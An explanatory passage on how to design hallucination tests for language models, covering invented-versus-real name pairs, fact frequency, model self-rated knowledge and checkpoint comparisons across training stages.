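| Vary how common the facts are | Established where the training text is public; an inference for other models |
| Compare several checkpoints | Established in research; an inference for testing before release |

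A model that answers "NA" to everything gets a perfect score on a test with only invented names, so invented names need to be paired with real ones. GPT-5 nano, the best model on the invented bacteria, also answered "NA" for about twice as many real species as most other models did. It may have lacked information about those species, or it may have answered "NA" despite having it. Only questions about the species' traits could show which.

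The names in each pair should look alike, as James Frida Zhu and James Frida Okafor do, so that a model can't tell them apart by style. The test should also include obscure facts about familiar names, since a test with only unfamiliar names would miss errors like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku made about Andrej Karpathy.

The singleton bound and the checkpoint studies both suggest that most of the hallucination risk comes from facts that are rare in the training text, so an average over mostly common facts would hide it. When the training text is private, researchers need another way to estimate how common a fact is. Münch and colleagues used the number of Google results for each real species, which ranged from 4 to 118 million.

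GPT-4's ratings of how much was known about a species followed these counts fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation for GPT-4o mini was only 0.36, partly because it rated knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4. When models had to choose a species' traits and could not abstain, their average accuracy, weighted equally across the possible answers, was 72.6% where they rated knowledge as limited and 79.7% where they rated it as extensive. A chatbot that answered only when it rated its knowledge as extensive would therefore still make many errors.

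Most tests compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced an error. A developer could ask the same paired questions at the end of pretraining, after fine-tuning on examples and after reinforcement learning. The base model may not be able to decline in words, so the developer would have to record its probabilities or sample many answers to each question. If "Lagos" already had a probability of 0.9 for Okafor at the end of pretraining, post-training failed to remove an overconfident error. If the base model spread its guesses over many cities and the finished chatbot always answered "Lagos", post-training created the overconfidence. For the known people, contrast sets would show whether the model's confidence changed on the facts it learned or forgot between stages.
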